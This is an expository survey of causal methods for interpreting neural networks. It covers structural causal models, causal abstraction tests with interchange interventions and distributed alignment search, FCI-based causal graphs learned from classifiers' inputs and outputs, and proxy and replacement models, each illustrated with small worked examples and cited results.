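# Unsupervised replacement models, causal abstraction and proxy models for interpreting neural networks

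## Networks as causal models and three ways to explain them

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units, and its behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Its designers choose how it learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out at the start of its survey. Interpretability is the effort to find out what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. One common strategy is to build a second, simpler model that stands in for the network and that a person can follow. This model might be a hand-written algorithm of a few steps, a second network with a separate control for each human concept, or a copy of the original with more readable parts in place of the unreadable ones. It counts as an explanation only so far as it behaves like the network,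 and much of the disagreement in this area is about what "behaves like" should mean.

Much of this work's vocabulary comes from the study of causation. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, justify this with the philosopher James Woodward's idea that an explanation answers questions about what would have been different. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow because a taller pole would cast a longer one. The shadow's length does not explain the pole's height, even though the correlation is the same in both directions. Finding out which explains which requires changing one and observing the other, at least in thought.

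### A network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of its parents and from outside inputs: V = F(parents of V, outside inputs). *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) gives the full definition.

A trained network fits this definition. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the network's activations (the numbers its units produce) as the variables, the calculations in its layers as the functions, and its connections as the arrows from parent to child. The outside inputs are the texts or images a researcher feeds in, and their distribution is part of the causal model. The same network is therefore a different causal model on arithmetic prompts than on factual questions, even though its weights are the same.

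Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has three hidden units and one output:

- Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- Y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. On the inputs 5 and 3, the hidden units take the values 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. The network always outputs the larger of its two inputs.

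A hard intervention forces a variable to a chosen value, cuts it off from its parents, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. A soft intervention replaces the variable's function with a different function instead of a constant. Suppose the inputs are still 5 and 3 and a researcher forces Y₁ to 0. Then Z = ½(0 + 0 + 8) = 4, which is neither of the inputs. Observing the network would not reveal this, because on the inputs 5 and 3 it always sets Y₁ to 2. Geiger and colleagues point out that neural networks are unusual because scientists can measure and set their small-scale variables exactly, but can do neither with those of brains, economies or the weather.

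### Two senses of "black box"

That holds only for someone who has access to the network, a condition that the phrase "black box" obscures. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend from one that is proprietary. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) makes the same distinction. For example, US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Its owner keeps it secret, but its documentation suggests that it isn't especially complicated.

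In practice, the methods here depend on which parts of a network a researcher can access. Some networks only return outputs for the inputs they are given. *OCCAM* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, can obtain the output scores for any image but has no access to weights, gradients or internal representations. It removes one concept at a time from an image and records how the scores change. Researchers can still experiment on such a network by changing its input, but they cannot directly set an internal variable such as Y₁ to 0.

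Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in other networks, so "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about them, as Geiger and colleagues write. But these numbers give a person no idea of what the network is doing, so researchers still lack a description of it.

### Three approaches

Causal abstraction usually means proposing an algorithm and testing whether the network implements it. The researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines such a model as a graph without cycles or randomness, with input nodes, output nodes and inner nodes for the intermediate steps. *Parasite Features* (2026) also treats the method as a comparison of two causal graphs, the network's and the algorithm's. An alignment map pairs each inner node with some part of the network's activations, and the researcher intervenes on both the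 causal model and the network and compares the results. This requires full access to the network, both to read activations and to overwrite them.

Such a test can distinguish between two possible explanations of the little network above, even though both give the right output for every pair of inputs. In the first, compare-and-copy, the network works out which input is larger and then copies that input, with the comparison stored in Y₁ and Y₂ together. In the second, gap-and-sum, it adds the gap between the inputs to their sum and halves the result, with the gap stored in Y₁ and Y₂ and the sum in Y₃. Suppose we run the network on 5 and 3 but force Y₁ and Y₂ to 0 and 4, the values they take on the inputs 2 and 6 (an interchange intervention). Compare-and-copy predicts 3, because the swap has flipped the comparison. Gap-and-sum predicts ½(4 + 8) = 6, which is what the network outputs. Geiger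 and colleagues offer compare-and-copy as an abstraction of this network, and it does match on ordinary inputs, but it predicts the wrong output for this swap.

A proxy model starts from human concepts instead of an algorithm. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, train a second network to give the same outputs as the original, both on a text and on a version of it in which one concept has changed. Their texts are restaurant reviews and their concepts are food, service, noise and ambiance. Crowdworkers labelled every review for each concept and also rewrote reviews, for example so that praise of the food became a complaint. A variant avoids the rewriting by using another real review that matches on every concept but one, though it still needs the labels. Training uses the original network's output scores, so query access to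 that network is enough. The explanation can only cover concepts that people have labelled.

The remaining approach is to learn a readable model from the network itself. Saulus and colleagues motivate it by noting that someone has to propose an algorithm before it can be tested. People can write one down for two-digit addition because they know how to add, but nobody can do so for a network that predicts how proteins fold. Saulus and colleagues' method records a network's activations and looks for a few hidden factors through which earlier units influence later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a replacement model for a language model. They replace its MLP layers (the blocks that process each word position separately) with transcoders, which are wide layers of features that learn to produce the same outputs with only a few features active at a time.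 Researchers need recorded activations to train the model and must be able to overwrite activations to check it.

| Approach | Task and inputs | Algorithm | Concept labels | Number of variables | Names given afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a proposed algorithm | Yes | Yes | No | Follows from the algorithm | No |
| Proxy model | Yes | No | Yes, with rewritten or matched texts | Follows from the list of concepts | No |
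| Learned factor graph | Inputs only | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replacement model | A broad body of text | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The methods in the last two rows are called "unsupervised" because nobody supplies labels or a hypothesis during training, but people still make choices before and after it. Saulus and colleagues tested their method on small networks that decide whether a number is divisible by 6, and they set it to find three factors. The obvious way to solve the task also uses three concepts (divisible by 2, by 3 and by 6), so that choice arguably reflects a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues choose the number of features, from 300,000 to 30 million, and then name the relevant ones by hand after reading the texts that activate them. They also group related features by hand because they found no automatic method that was good enough. They report naming features incorrectly even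 in arithmetic, where they mistook a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" for one meaning "the sum ends in 5".

### Output agreement, reconstruction error and interventional faithfulness

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to put all these methods on one footing. It treats an explanation as a surrogate that answers questions about the network, and scores it by its average error:

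L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[ D(q(C), S_e(q)) ]

Here q is a question, μ is the distribution the questions are drawn from, q(C) is the network's true answer, S_e(q) is the answer that explanation e gives, and D measures the distance between the two answers. The choice of μ matters most, because researchers who all call an explanation "faithful" may have asked quite different questions.

Output agreement measures only whether the simple model and the network give the same output on ordinary inputs. The largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer language model matches the original's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) about 50% of the time. The researchers excluded easy prompts by keeping only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

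Reconstruction error is also measured on ordinary inputs, but it compares the imitated internal activations with the real ones. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

A simple model is interventionally faithful if it predicts how the network responds when someone changes something inside it. Ameisen and colleagues call this mechanistic faithfulness. They note that the other two measures do not guarantee it, because a replacement model with no reconstruction error on its training data could still have learned a different function and fail on unfamiliar inputs.

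Rudin uses COMPAS to show that one model can approximate another's outputs without computing them the same way. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can track the scores fairly well even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history.

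A cleaner case, from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, fits on two lines. Every variable is 0 or 1:

```
Network:      A := X,  B := X,  Y := A or B
Explanation:  A := X,  Y := A
```

The outputs agree on every possible input. But if we set X to 0 and force B to 1, the network outputs 1, while the explanation still predicts 0 because it leaves out B. An explanation that kept B and dropped A would match the network on every input too, but would fail when X is 0 and A is forced to 1. The two explanations are equally short, so preferring shorter ones doesn't help choose between them. Only the explanation with both paths passes once we also test interventions on A and B.

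More questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer all of them correctly. This is the argument for interventions, but it doesn't determine which ones to run. In the two-line network, A and B clearly need separate tests, but in a large network the redundant paths may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows beforehand where to look. So a certificate for an explanation, meaning a claim backed by a proof or a stated error probability, has to specify the questions it covers.

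### What "graphical model" covers

Nearly all of these explanations are drawn as boxes and arrows, and papers use the terms "causal graph" or "graphical model" for objects that have little else in common.

Each of the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues describes a computation on one prompt, so a different prompt gives a different graph. The boxes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on it, the possible outputs, and error terms for what the transcoders missed. The number on each arrow is the amount that one box adds to the next. Their opening example traces how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

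In the graphs of Saulus and colleagues, arrows run from units of the network to a hidden factor and from the factor to later units. The factor summarizes what the earlier units pass on. Each graph is meant to hold across all the network's inputs, and an arrow shows that one node depends on another, but not by how much.

Sani and colleagues use a graph of the older, statistical kind. Its boxes are features annotated by people in the images, such as a curved beak, plus one box for the network's prediction. The arrows come from patterns of statistical independence across many images. A plain arrow from a feature to the prediction means the feature is a cause of the prediction. A two-headed arrow means an unmeasured variable causes both, and a circle at the tail of an arrow means the data can't determine whether the feature is a cause, shares a hidden cause with the prediction, or both. The graph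 contains no activations, and building it requires only the annotations and the network's predictions. Sani and colleagues call it an intentionally coarse approximation, since the network actually computes its prediction from pixels.

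## Causal graphs learned from a network's inputs and outputs

A researcher can learn a causal graph of a network without looking at its internals. Sani and colleagues see this as useful for auditing, because an outsider can examine a proprietary model using only its predictions.

### From labelled images to a partial graph

Sani and colleagues start with an ordinary classifier trained on pixels. They then choose a much shorter list of features that people can recognise and could in principle change, such as the shape of a bird's wing or fluid around the lungs in an X-ray. They make a table with a row for each image, a column for each feature and a final column for the network's prediction. This column must hold the prediction rather than the correct answer because the aim is to explain the network.

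They run an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference (FCI) on this table. FCI begins with a link between every pair of columns. It deletes a link if its two columns are statistically independent, either across all the images or among images that share the same values of some other features. Then it works out which way the remaining links can point. Sani and colleagues add the constraint that a prediction cannot cause anything in the image.

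Deleting links in this way assumes that independence in the data reflects a missing link rather than two effects that cancel, an assumption called faithfulness. If stripes on a wing raised the "sparrow" score through one causal path and lowered it equally through another, FCI would treat stripes as irrelevant. The method also assumes that no feature fully determines another and that the causal relations contain no loops.

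### Why several graphs fit the same observations

Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, gives an example with three variables. X, Y and W are all correlated, but X carries no further information about W once we know Y. If the effects are linear and the noise follows a bell curve, three graphs can produce exactly the same data:

- X → Y → W
- X ← Y → W
- X ← Y ← W

Suppose X, Y and W are each scaled to a variance of 1, and the correlations are 0.8 between X and Y, 0.5 between Y and W, and 0.4 between X and W. All three graphs can reproduce these correlations. But if someone raises X by one unit, W rises by 0.4 on average under the first graph and doesn't change under the other two. Collecting more data doesn't show which graph is right, because it only gives more precise estimates of correlations that fit all three graphs equally well.

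Now let W be a network's prediction. Predictions can't cause features, which rules out the third graph, and Y affects the prediction in both remaining graphs. But if there can be unlabelled features, another graph also fits, in which Y causes X and an unlabelled feature causes both Y and W. This graph can produce exactly the same correlations, even though neither X nor Y affects the prediction.

Sometimes the data settle the question. Suppose two unrelated features, X₁ and X₂, both correlate with Y, and become correlated with each other among images that have the same Y. This pattern arises when two variables influence a third, so Y does not cause X₁. Suppose also that X₁ carries no information about the prediction once we know Y. Then Y and the prediction can't share an unlabelled cause, because such a cause would leave X₁ and the prediction correlated among images with the same Y. Y must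 therefore affect the prediction.

Researchers can also learn more from the same data by assuming more about it. Ni shows that if the noise in the three-variable example does not follow a bell curve, the first two graphs no longer produce the same data. But the basic version of that argument fails when there are hidden common causes, which an auditor with a short list of labelled features can seldom rule out.

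FCI therefore returns a partial ancestral graph, which records what all the fitting graphs have in common. An arrowhead at one end of an edge means that the variable there does not cause the variable at the other end, a tail means that it does, and a circle means that it does in some fitting graphs but not in others. In the table below, Z is a labelled feature and Ŷ is the prediction. The last row, for an edge between two features, follows *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026).

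| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction, perhaps by way of other features |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z is not a cause; an unmeasured variable causes both |
| Z ∘→ Ŷ | Z is a cause, or an unmeasured variable causes both, or both are true |
| No edge | Z and the prediction are independent, given some set of the other features |
| Z₁ ∘–∘ Z₂ | The data leave the causal relation between the two features entirely open |

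### Shapes, birds and chest X-rays

Sani and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial images, so they knew how the data were generated. They made 5,000 images containing bars, circles and rectangles, and gave each a yes-or-no response. Vertical bars and circles made a "yes" more likely. Rectangles had no effect on the response, but they appeared more often alongside circles and horizontal bars. A ResNet18, a standard image network, learned to predict the response with 81% accuracy. The researchers then left circles off the list of features, as an auditor might by mistake.

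FCI marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction and joined rectangles to the prediction with a two-headed arrow. Both results are correct, and the second is a useful sign that an important feature is missing. FCI infers this from the horizontal bars. Among images with the same vertical bars, the presence of a horizontal bar is unrelated to the prediction, but the two become related among those that also contain a rectangle. This is because a rectangle without a horizontal bar to explain it makes a circle more likely, and circles raise the prediction.

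Their two experiments on real images, from 2020, are small by present standards. In the first, they trained a ResNet18 to sort 3,538 bird photographs into nine groups, and it reached 87% accuracy on test images. The photographs came with 312 yes-or-no annotations, which the researchers merged into 26 features. They ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data and counted how often it identified each feature as a cause or possible cause. Wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable, followed by tail shape. This count combines plain arrows with arrows that have a circle at the tail, so a high count doesn't rule out an unlabelled common cause.

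The second experiment used 239 chest X-rays and a pneumonia classifier with 75% accuracy. The method identified three findings from the radiology reports as stable possible causes: collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), infiltration and effusion. Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because doctors associate all three with pneumonia. But the control images were ones whose reports listed no findings, so all seven feature labels are 0 for every control. Any image with a finding is therefore a pneumonia case, and each finding would correlate with the output of a reasonably accurate classifier even if the classifier did not use that finding.

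Sani and colleagues call their reading of these results subjective and say that they have no expertise in birds or lungs. Nobody knows the true causal graph of either classifier, so the learned graphs can't be checked against it. The researchers suggest editing images instead, for example by adding a realistic effusion to an X-ray and checking whether the prediction changes.

Some more recent work learns the graph from real outcomes instead of a model's predictions. Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, run FCI on records of 891 Titanic passengers, with actual survival as the outcome, so the graph describes how survival was related to the passengers' characteristics. They compare it with a decision tree and with feature-importance scores, and sex, class and age are prominent in all three. But any reasonable analysis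 of the same records would pick out those features, so the agreement is weak evidence of how a particular model works.

### A graph of an agent's behaviour

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, apply the idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to earn reward. Their main example is MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build units and fight. Experts choose the graph's variables, which are counts of each side's units and buildings. The researchers replay games played by an already trained agent, so the graph describes that original agent.

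The method avoids independence tests, which are slow. For each pair of count variables, it fits a sum of many small decision trees to predict the change in one from the current value of the other, with the remaining counts held fixed. It draws an arrow between the two if the central 95% of the estimated effects all lie on the same side of zero. On a small version of MicroRTS with 14 variables, this took half a second, compared with 7.4 seconds for FCI.

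This speed requires assuming that there are no hidden common causes. Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that the variables include everything relevant about the state of the game. But unit counts leave out the units' positions and damage, both of which the agent can see.

To test fidelity, Zhang and colleagues predicted the agent's actions from the variables with arrows into the action. On the small MicroRTS, accuracy was 86.0%, against 80.3% for a decision tree. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, it was 91.4%, against 94.1% for the decision tree. The comparison doesn't isolate the graph's contribution, because their predictor sums many trees and so is more flexible than a single tree. In a study with eight experienced players, those who saw the causal graphs correctly answered 8 of 8 questions about what would happen next, against 4 of 8 for those who saw feature-importance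 scores and earlier game states. Zhang and colleagues call this study exploratory.

The arrows are less stable. Moving from a 90% to a 95% threshold removes five of them, including the one from red Barracks to red Heavy units, even though Barracks are the buildings that produce Heavy units. Moving to 99% removes three more, two of them between blue Heavy and blue Ranged units, a pair that Zhang and colleagues interpret elsewhere as a trade-off in the agent's production plans. Many arrows also reflect the opponent's moves and the rules of the game as well as the agent's choices. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their graphs are faithful to the agent's behaviour over the recorded games, and they explicitly do not claim that the graphs recover its internal reasoning.

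### Editing the input

Changing an input and running the network again removes much of the ambiguity about direction. People do this informally. For example, Sani and colleagues describe users of Google's image-labelling service who found that it labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When the users crudely recoloured the skin to a light beige, the label changed to "monocular".

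*OCCAM* automates this kind of test. A multimodal language model lists the concepts it sees in an image, a second model outlines each one, and a third paints over it with plausible background. The effect of a concept is the drop in the score of the class that the classifier originally chose:

effect = score on the original image − score on the edited image

The variables therefore come from another AI system's description of each image, with no fixed vocabulary. The measurements are of the original, unmodified classifier. Removing the most influential concept cut a ResNet50's confidence in its original answer by 94% on average, compared with 84% for concepts chosen by CE-FAM, a method that reads internal activations. In a separate test on CLIP ViT-B/16, a model that matches images to text, removing one influential concept from each image reduced accuracy from 69% to 23%, and removing three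 reduced it to 7%.

These effects come from actual edits, but it is harder to say what each edit changed. In an example with a macaw, the concepts with very large effects include "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird" and "macaw", while "beak" and "eye" have small ones. The first four presumably cover almost the same pixels, so painting over any of them removes the whole bird and can't show which description matters. This kind of edit also can't remove a wing's pattern and leave its shape. *OCCAM* checks that the edited images resemble the originals as a collection, which makes gross artefacts unlikely but doesn't exclude a misleading cue in a particular image.

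*OCCAM* stores its results in a different kind of graph from a partial ancestral graph. Its edges connect images to their concepts and predicted classes, and separate evidence nodes hold the measured effects. Averaging those effects over many images gives a profile of each class. The graph organises the causal evidence, which comes from the edits.

### A graph inside a new predictor

*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) finds concepts without labels or a language model. It cuts images into patches, runs each patch through a pretrained network, and records the activations in a late layer. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates each patch's activations as a sum of 6 to 16 shared patterns, in amounts that are never negative. A scoring rule picks the number of patterns. Each pattern becomes a concept, which people name afterwards by looking at the patches where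 it is strongest. Because the method uses activations, it is not strictly an input-output method.

The concepts become the nodes of a graph for each image, and a new classifier learns to make predictions from that graph. Every node connects to every other, so the presence of an edge carries no information. The classifier learns how much weight to put on each edge.

The pretrained network stays frozen, but the explanation concerns the new classifier, whose performance shows that it is a different predictor. On PH2, a set of 200 skin-lesion images, it separates melanomas from harmless moles better than an ordinary ResNet-50 (an AUC of 0.960 against 0.903, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). On another skin dataset, where it is built on a smaller network, it does worse than the ordinary version (0.830 against 0.901).

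Hossain and colleagues test their explanations by deleting concepts in order of estimated importance and tracking how the prediction changes. On PH2, this order scores 0.742 and a random order scores 0.899. A lower score means that the early deletions did more damage, so this is good evidence that the ranking reflects what the new classifier uses. That would help a hospital willing to adopt the new classifier, but not one that wants to audit its existing classifier.

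### What high output agreement leaves open

Even when a simple model does imitate the original network, a high agreement score can hide the part that matters. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fits a linear model g to the outputs of a network f and defines a linearity score, the share of the variation in the network's output that the linear model captures:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

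On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linear imitation of the network scored 0.92, which most people would call faithful. The network explained 87% of the variation in actual costs, a linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78%, and the imitation explained only 67%. The small part of the network's behaviour that the imitation missed included what made the network better than a linear model.

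An explanation of a network doesn't have to be good at the network's task, so the 67% is not a failure in itself. It becomes a problem when someone uses the imitation to explain why the network performs well. In Eshbaugh's housing data, the imitation also agreed with the network about equally well in middle-income and high-income areas, with a linearity score of about 0.65 in both. Yet it predicted house prices much less accurately than the network in middle-income areas and more accurately in high-income areas, which were absent from training.

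Even perfect agreement with the network's outputs would not determine its internal steps. For example, no table of inputs and outputs could show whether the small network that picks the larger number uses compare-and-copy or gap-and-sum. More generally, *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking the written reasoning of language models, proves that if two mechanisms respond identically to every intervention a detector can use, neither more data of the same kind nor a larger detector will distinguish them.

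Under the assumptions that FCI needs, an auditor with only query access can use observations to show that a prediction depends on wing shape. Observations can also show that the list of features is missing something important. By editing the wing out of images, the auditor can measure how much the prediction changes. But finding out whether the network computes wing shape as a separate step, and what it does with the result, requires intervening on its activations.

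## Causal abstraction tests of a proposed algorithm

A researcher with access to a network's activations can test a proposed algorithm one intermediate step at a time. For example, a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, might compute S = x + y and then add z, start with y + z instead, or combine all three in a single step. All of these methods give the same answers. Causal abstraction defines what it means for the network to use one method rather than another, and the tests below approximate that definition with a limited number of experiments.

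### Two maps between network and algorithm

Geiger and colleagues treat the network and the algorithm as two structural causal models, L (low-level) and H (high-level), with two maps from the first to the second. The state map τ turns a full set of the network's activations into values for the algorithm's variables. The intervention map ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Let Solve(M) stand for the values that all the variables of a model M take when it runs. The algorithm then correctly describes the network if

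τ(Solve(L with i)) = Solve(H with ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, someone intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the resulting activations into the algorithm's terms. On the right, they translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. Both routes have to end at the same values.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone doesn't specify where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, does this by dividing the network's units into separate groups, one for each of the algorithm's variables and one for the units the algorithm ignores. For each variable, a function computes its value from the activations in its group. Together these functions make up τ, and ω covers the interventions that set a whole group at once.

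Getting from a network to an algorithm this way takes three operations: ignoring some units, merging others into groups, and treating different activations of a group as the same value. The third explains why compare-and-copy failed to describe the small network that outputs the larger of two numbers. Compare-and-copy keeps only the sign of x₁ − x₂, but the network needs the size of the difference to compute its output.

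### Swapping activations between two inputs

To use the definition, a researcher must know which value of S a given set of activations represents. An interchange intervention uses only activations that some real input produces, so the researcher can find the value of S by running the algorithm on that input. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, and overwrites some of its activations with those from another input, the source.

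Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), the source is (4, 5, 7), and the researcher suspects that a group of units, the site, stores S. Without intervention, the output on the base is 6. On the source, S is 4 + 5 = 9, so setting S to 9 in the algorithm and leaving z at 3 gives 12. The researcher then copies the site's activations from the source run into the base run and runs the later layers. If the site stores x + y, the network also outputs 12. If it stores y + z, the copied value is 5 + 7 = 12, the network adds the base's x, and the output is 13.

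A 13 doesn't show what the site does store, since a site for x + z would also give 11 + 2 = 13. The choice of source matters here. With (2, 4, 7) as the source, every possibility gives a different output:

| What the site stores | Output with source (4, 5, 7) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 10 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
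| x + z | 13 | 11 |
| y + z | 13 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 16 | 13 |

Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these trials in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap]

N is the number of trials, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. If the base and source were always the same input, IIA would just measure output agreement.

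Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a small example of how the two can come apart. Their network decides whether two inputs, a and b, are both 1, using two hidden units:

- H₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b
- H₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b
- Output "true" if H₁ + H₂ > 1

The network is right on all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores a in H₁ and b in H₂ and checks that both are 1. The base input is a = 0, b = 1, and the source input is a = 1, b = 0. When the source's value of H₁ replaces the base's, both of the algorithm's stored values are 1, so it predicts "true". But the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false".

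With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two units to swap, there are 32 possible trials. The network passes 26 of them, for an IIA of 81.25%. It passes all 24 trials where the algorithm predicts "false", but only 2 of the 8 where the algorithm predicts "true". An IIA figure therefore means little unless we know how often a network would match the predictions by default.

### Finding a variable spread over many units

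The two hidden units in that example at least roughly correspond to a and b. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many units, and each unit takes part in storing several variables. Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate this with another network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden units store the inputs at a 20° tilt:

- Y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
- Y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
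- Output 1 if 1.28Y₁ + 0.60Y₂ = 2, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Swapping x₁ should produce (1, 1) and an output of 1. But copying Y₁ from the source leaves both units at 0.94, so the sum is about 1.77 and the output is 0. If the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20°, the two coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first coordinate and undoing the rotation then gives the correct output.

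Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It looks for k directions in the activation space and replaces only the part of the base's activations that lies along them:

h′ = h_base + R Rᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The columns of R are the k directions, which are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. To train R, the researcher draws many pairs of inputs and works out what the algorithm would output after each swap. Gradient descent then adjusts R, while the network's weights stay fixed, so that the network gives those outputs as often as possible when h′ replaces its own activations.

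An early test used the hierarchical equality task, in which a network sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) recounts that researchers could not match groups of units to this algorithm until they rotated the activations of a layer.

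Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied DAS to the addition problem above. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. At each layer they looked for a 256-dimensional subspace that stored x, y, z, one of the partial sums, or the total. Up to layer 4 they could find x, y and z separately. By layer 11 they could find only the total. In the layers between, no partial sum passed all the swaps, though x + y did better than y + z or x + z. They suggest x + y did better because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can use x but not z when it processes y.

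The search for the total succeeded perfectly at every layer, even those where the network had not yet added anything. Swapping everything the output depends on always produces the source's answer, as this hypothesis predicts. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model because it does not specify any intermediate steps.

### Where the task specification enters

Researchers specify much of the task before the search begins. In the GPT-2 experiment, they chose the task and its 1,000 inputs, defined which tokens count as x, y and z, and wrote down the candidate algorithms. They also chose the layers to search and the size of the subspace. An extension called Boundless DAS learns the subspace size, but not the rest.

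The algorithm is also used in training, where its predictions are the targets. To score a candidate rotation on (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7), DAS needs the algorithm's answer after the swap, which is 12. In this sense DAS is a supervised method, even though nobody labels any activations. If every candidate scores badly, the researcher can't tell whether the algorithm, the site or the kind of map is wrong. DAS tests only variables that someone has already proposed, so some researchers instead try to discover the high-level model without a hypothesis.

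### Training a network to follow the algorithm

Interchange intervention training (IIT) uses the same trials to change a network. Geiger and colleagues introduced it in their 2022 paper. They fix the site for each variable in advance and train the weights so that the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's:

loss = Σ over base and source of Loss(algorithm's output after the swap, network's output after the swap)

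Because the swapped activations come from the source run, the training signal flows back through both runs, and the weights below the site receive two updates. In the two-unit network, one update raises the weight of a in H₁ from 0.45 to about 0.50 and the weight of b in H₂ from 0.5 to about 0.55, with slight changes elsewhere. The IIA rises from 81.25% to 100%, and the network still gets all four ordinary inputs right.

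They then tried IIT on larger networks. In one task, each image shows four handwritten digits in a square, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training images leave out certain digits from each of the three answer positions. A ResNet18 trained in the usual way scored 99% on the training images and 0% on the test images. With IIT it scored 94% on the test images, and its test IIA rose from 21% to 95%.

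This result depended on allowing swaps between different positions, which added the knowledge that a 3 means the same thing wherever it appears. Without those swaps, IIT scored 0.09% on the test images. Swapping quarters of the images instead, and using the algorithm to label the results, reached 91% without changing any internal activations. Much of the improvement in accuracy may therefore come from the task knowledge built into the algorithm, regardless of how that knowledge reaches the network.

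An experiment on sentence pairs shows more clearly what IIT adds. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. When they added new sentence pairs built with the algorithm, BERT answered perfectly but had a very low IIA. With IIT, its accuracy and IIA were both close to 100% when they placed the variable in layer 6 or later. The two networks were about equally accurate but differed in whether they used the proposed intermediate step.

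IIT doesn't always build the algorithm into the network. In a task where a network follows commands in a grid world, the best version, which combined IIT with a second training objective, got 26% of action sequences exactly right when they were longer than those in training. Its IIA on those sequences was 8%. Where IIT does succeed, the finding applies to the newly trained network and isn't evidence of how an existing network solves the problem.

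### What a perfect score establishes

Geiger and colleagues give a short proof that if the IIT loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The converse is false, because causal abstraction only requires every swap to give the right output, while the loss also depends on how far each output is from the cutoff. For example, the small network has 100% IIA after its update, but its loss isn't zero.

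A 100% IIA for S supports only a reduced algorithm in which S is the sole intermediate variable. If the full algorithm has several, the network could pass when each is swapped alone but fail when two are swapped together, so the trials need to include joint swaps. The trials also use only activations that some input produces, so they don't test what the network would do if the site were set to a value that never occurs. Under this way of matching activations to variables, such a value has no meaning in the algorithm anyway.

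When each input is three numbers from 1 to 10, there are a million ordered pairs of inputs, and a researcher can test them all. With sentences, researchers have to sample, so a perfect score means only that the sample contained no failures. Putting a confidence bound on the failure rate among the remaining pairs is a separate problem. Even a perfect score over every pair may be uninformative, as the trivial model shows.

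### Making sense of partial success

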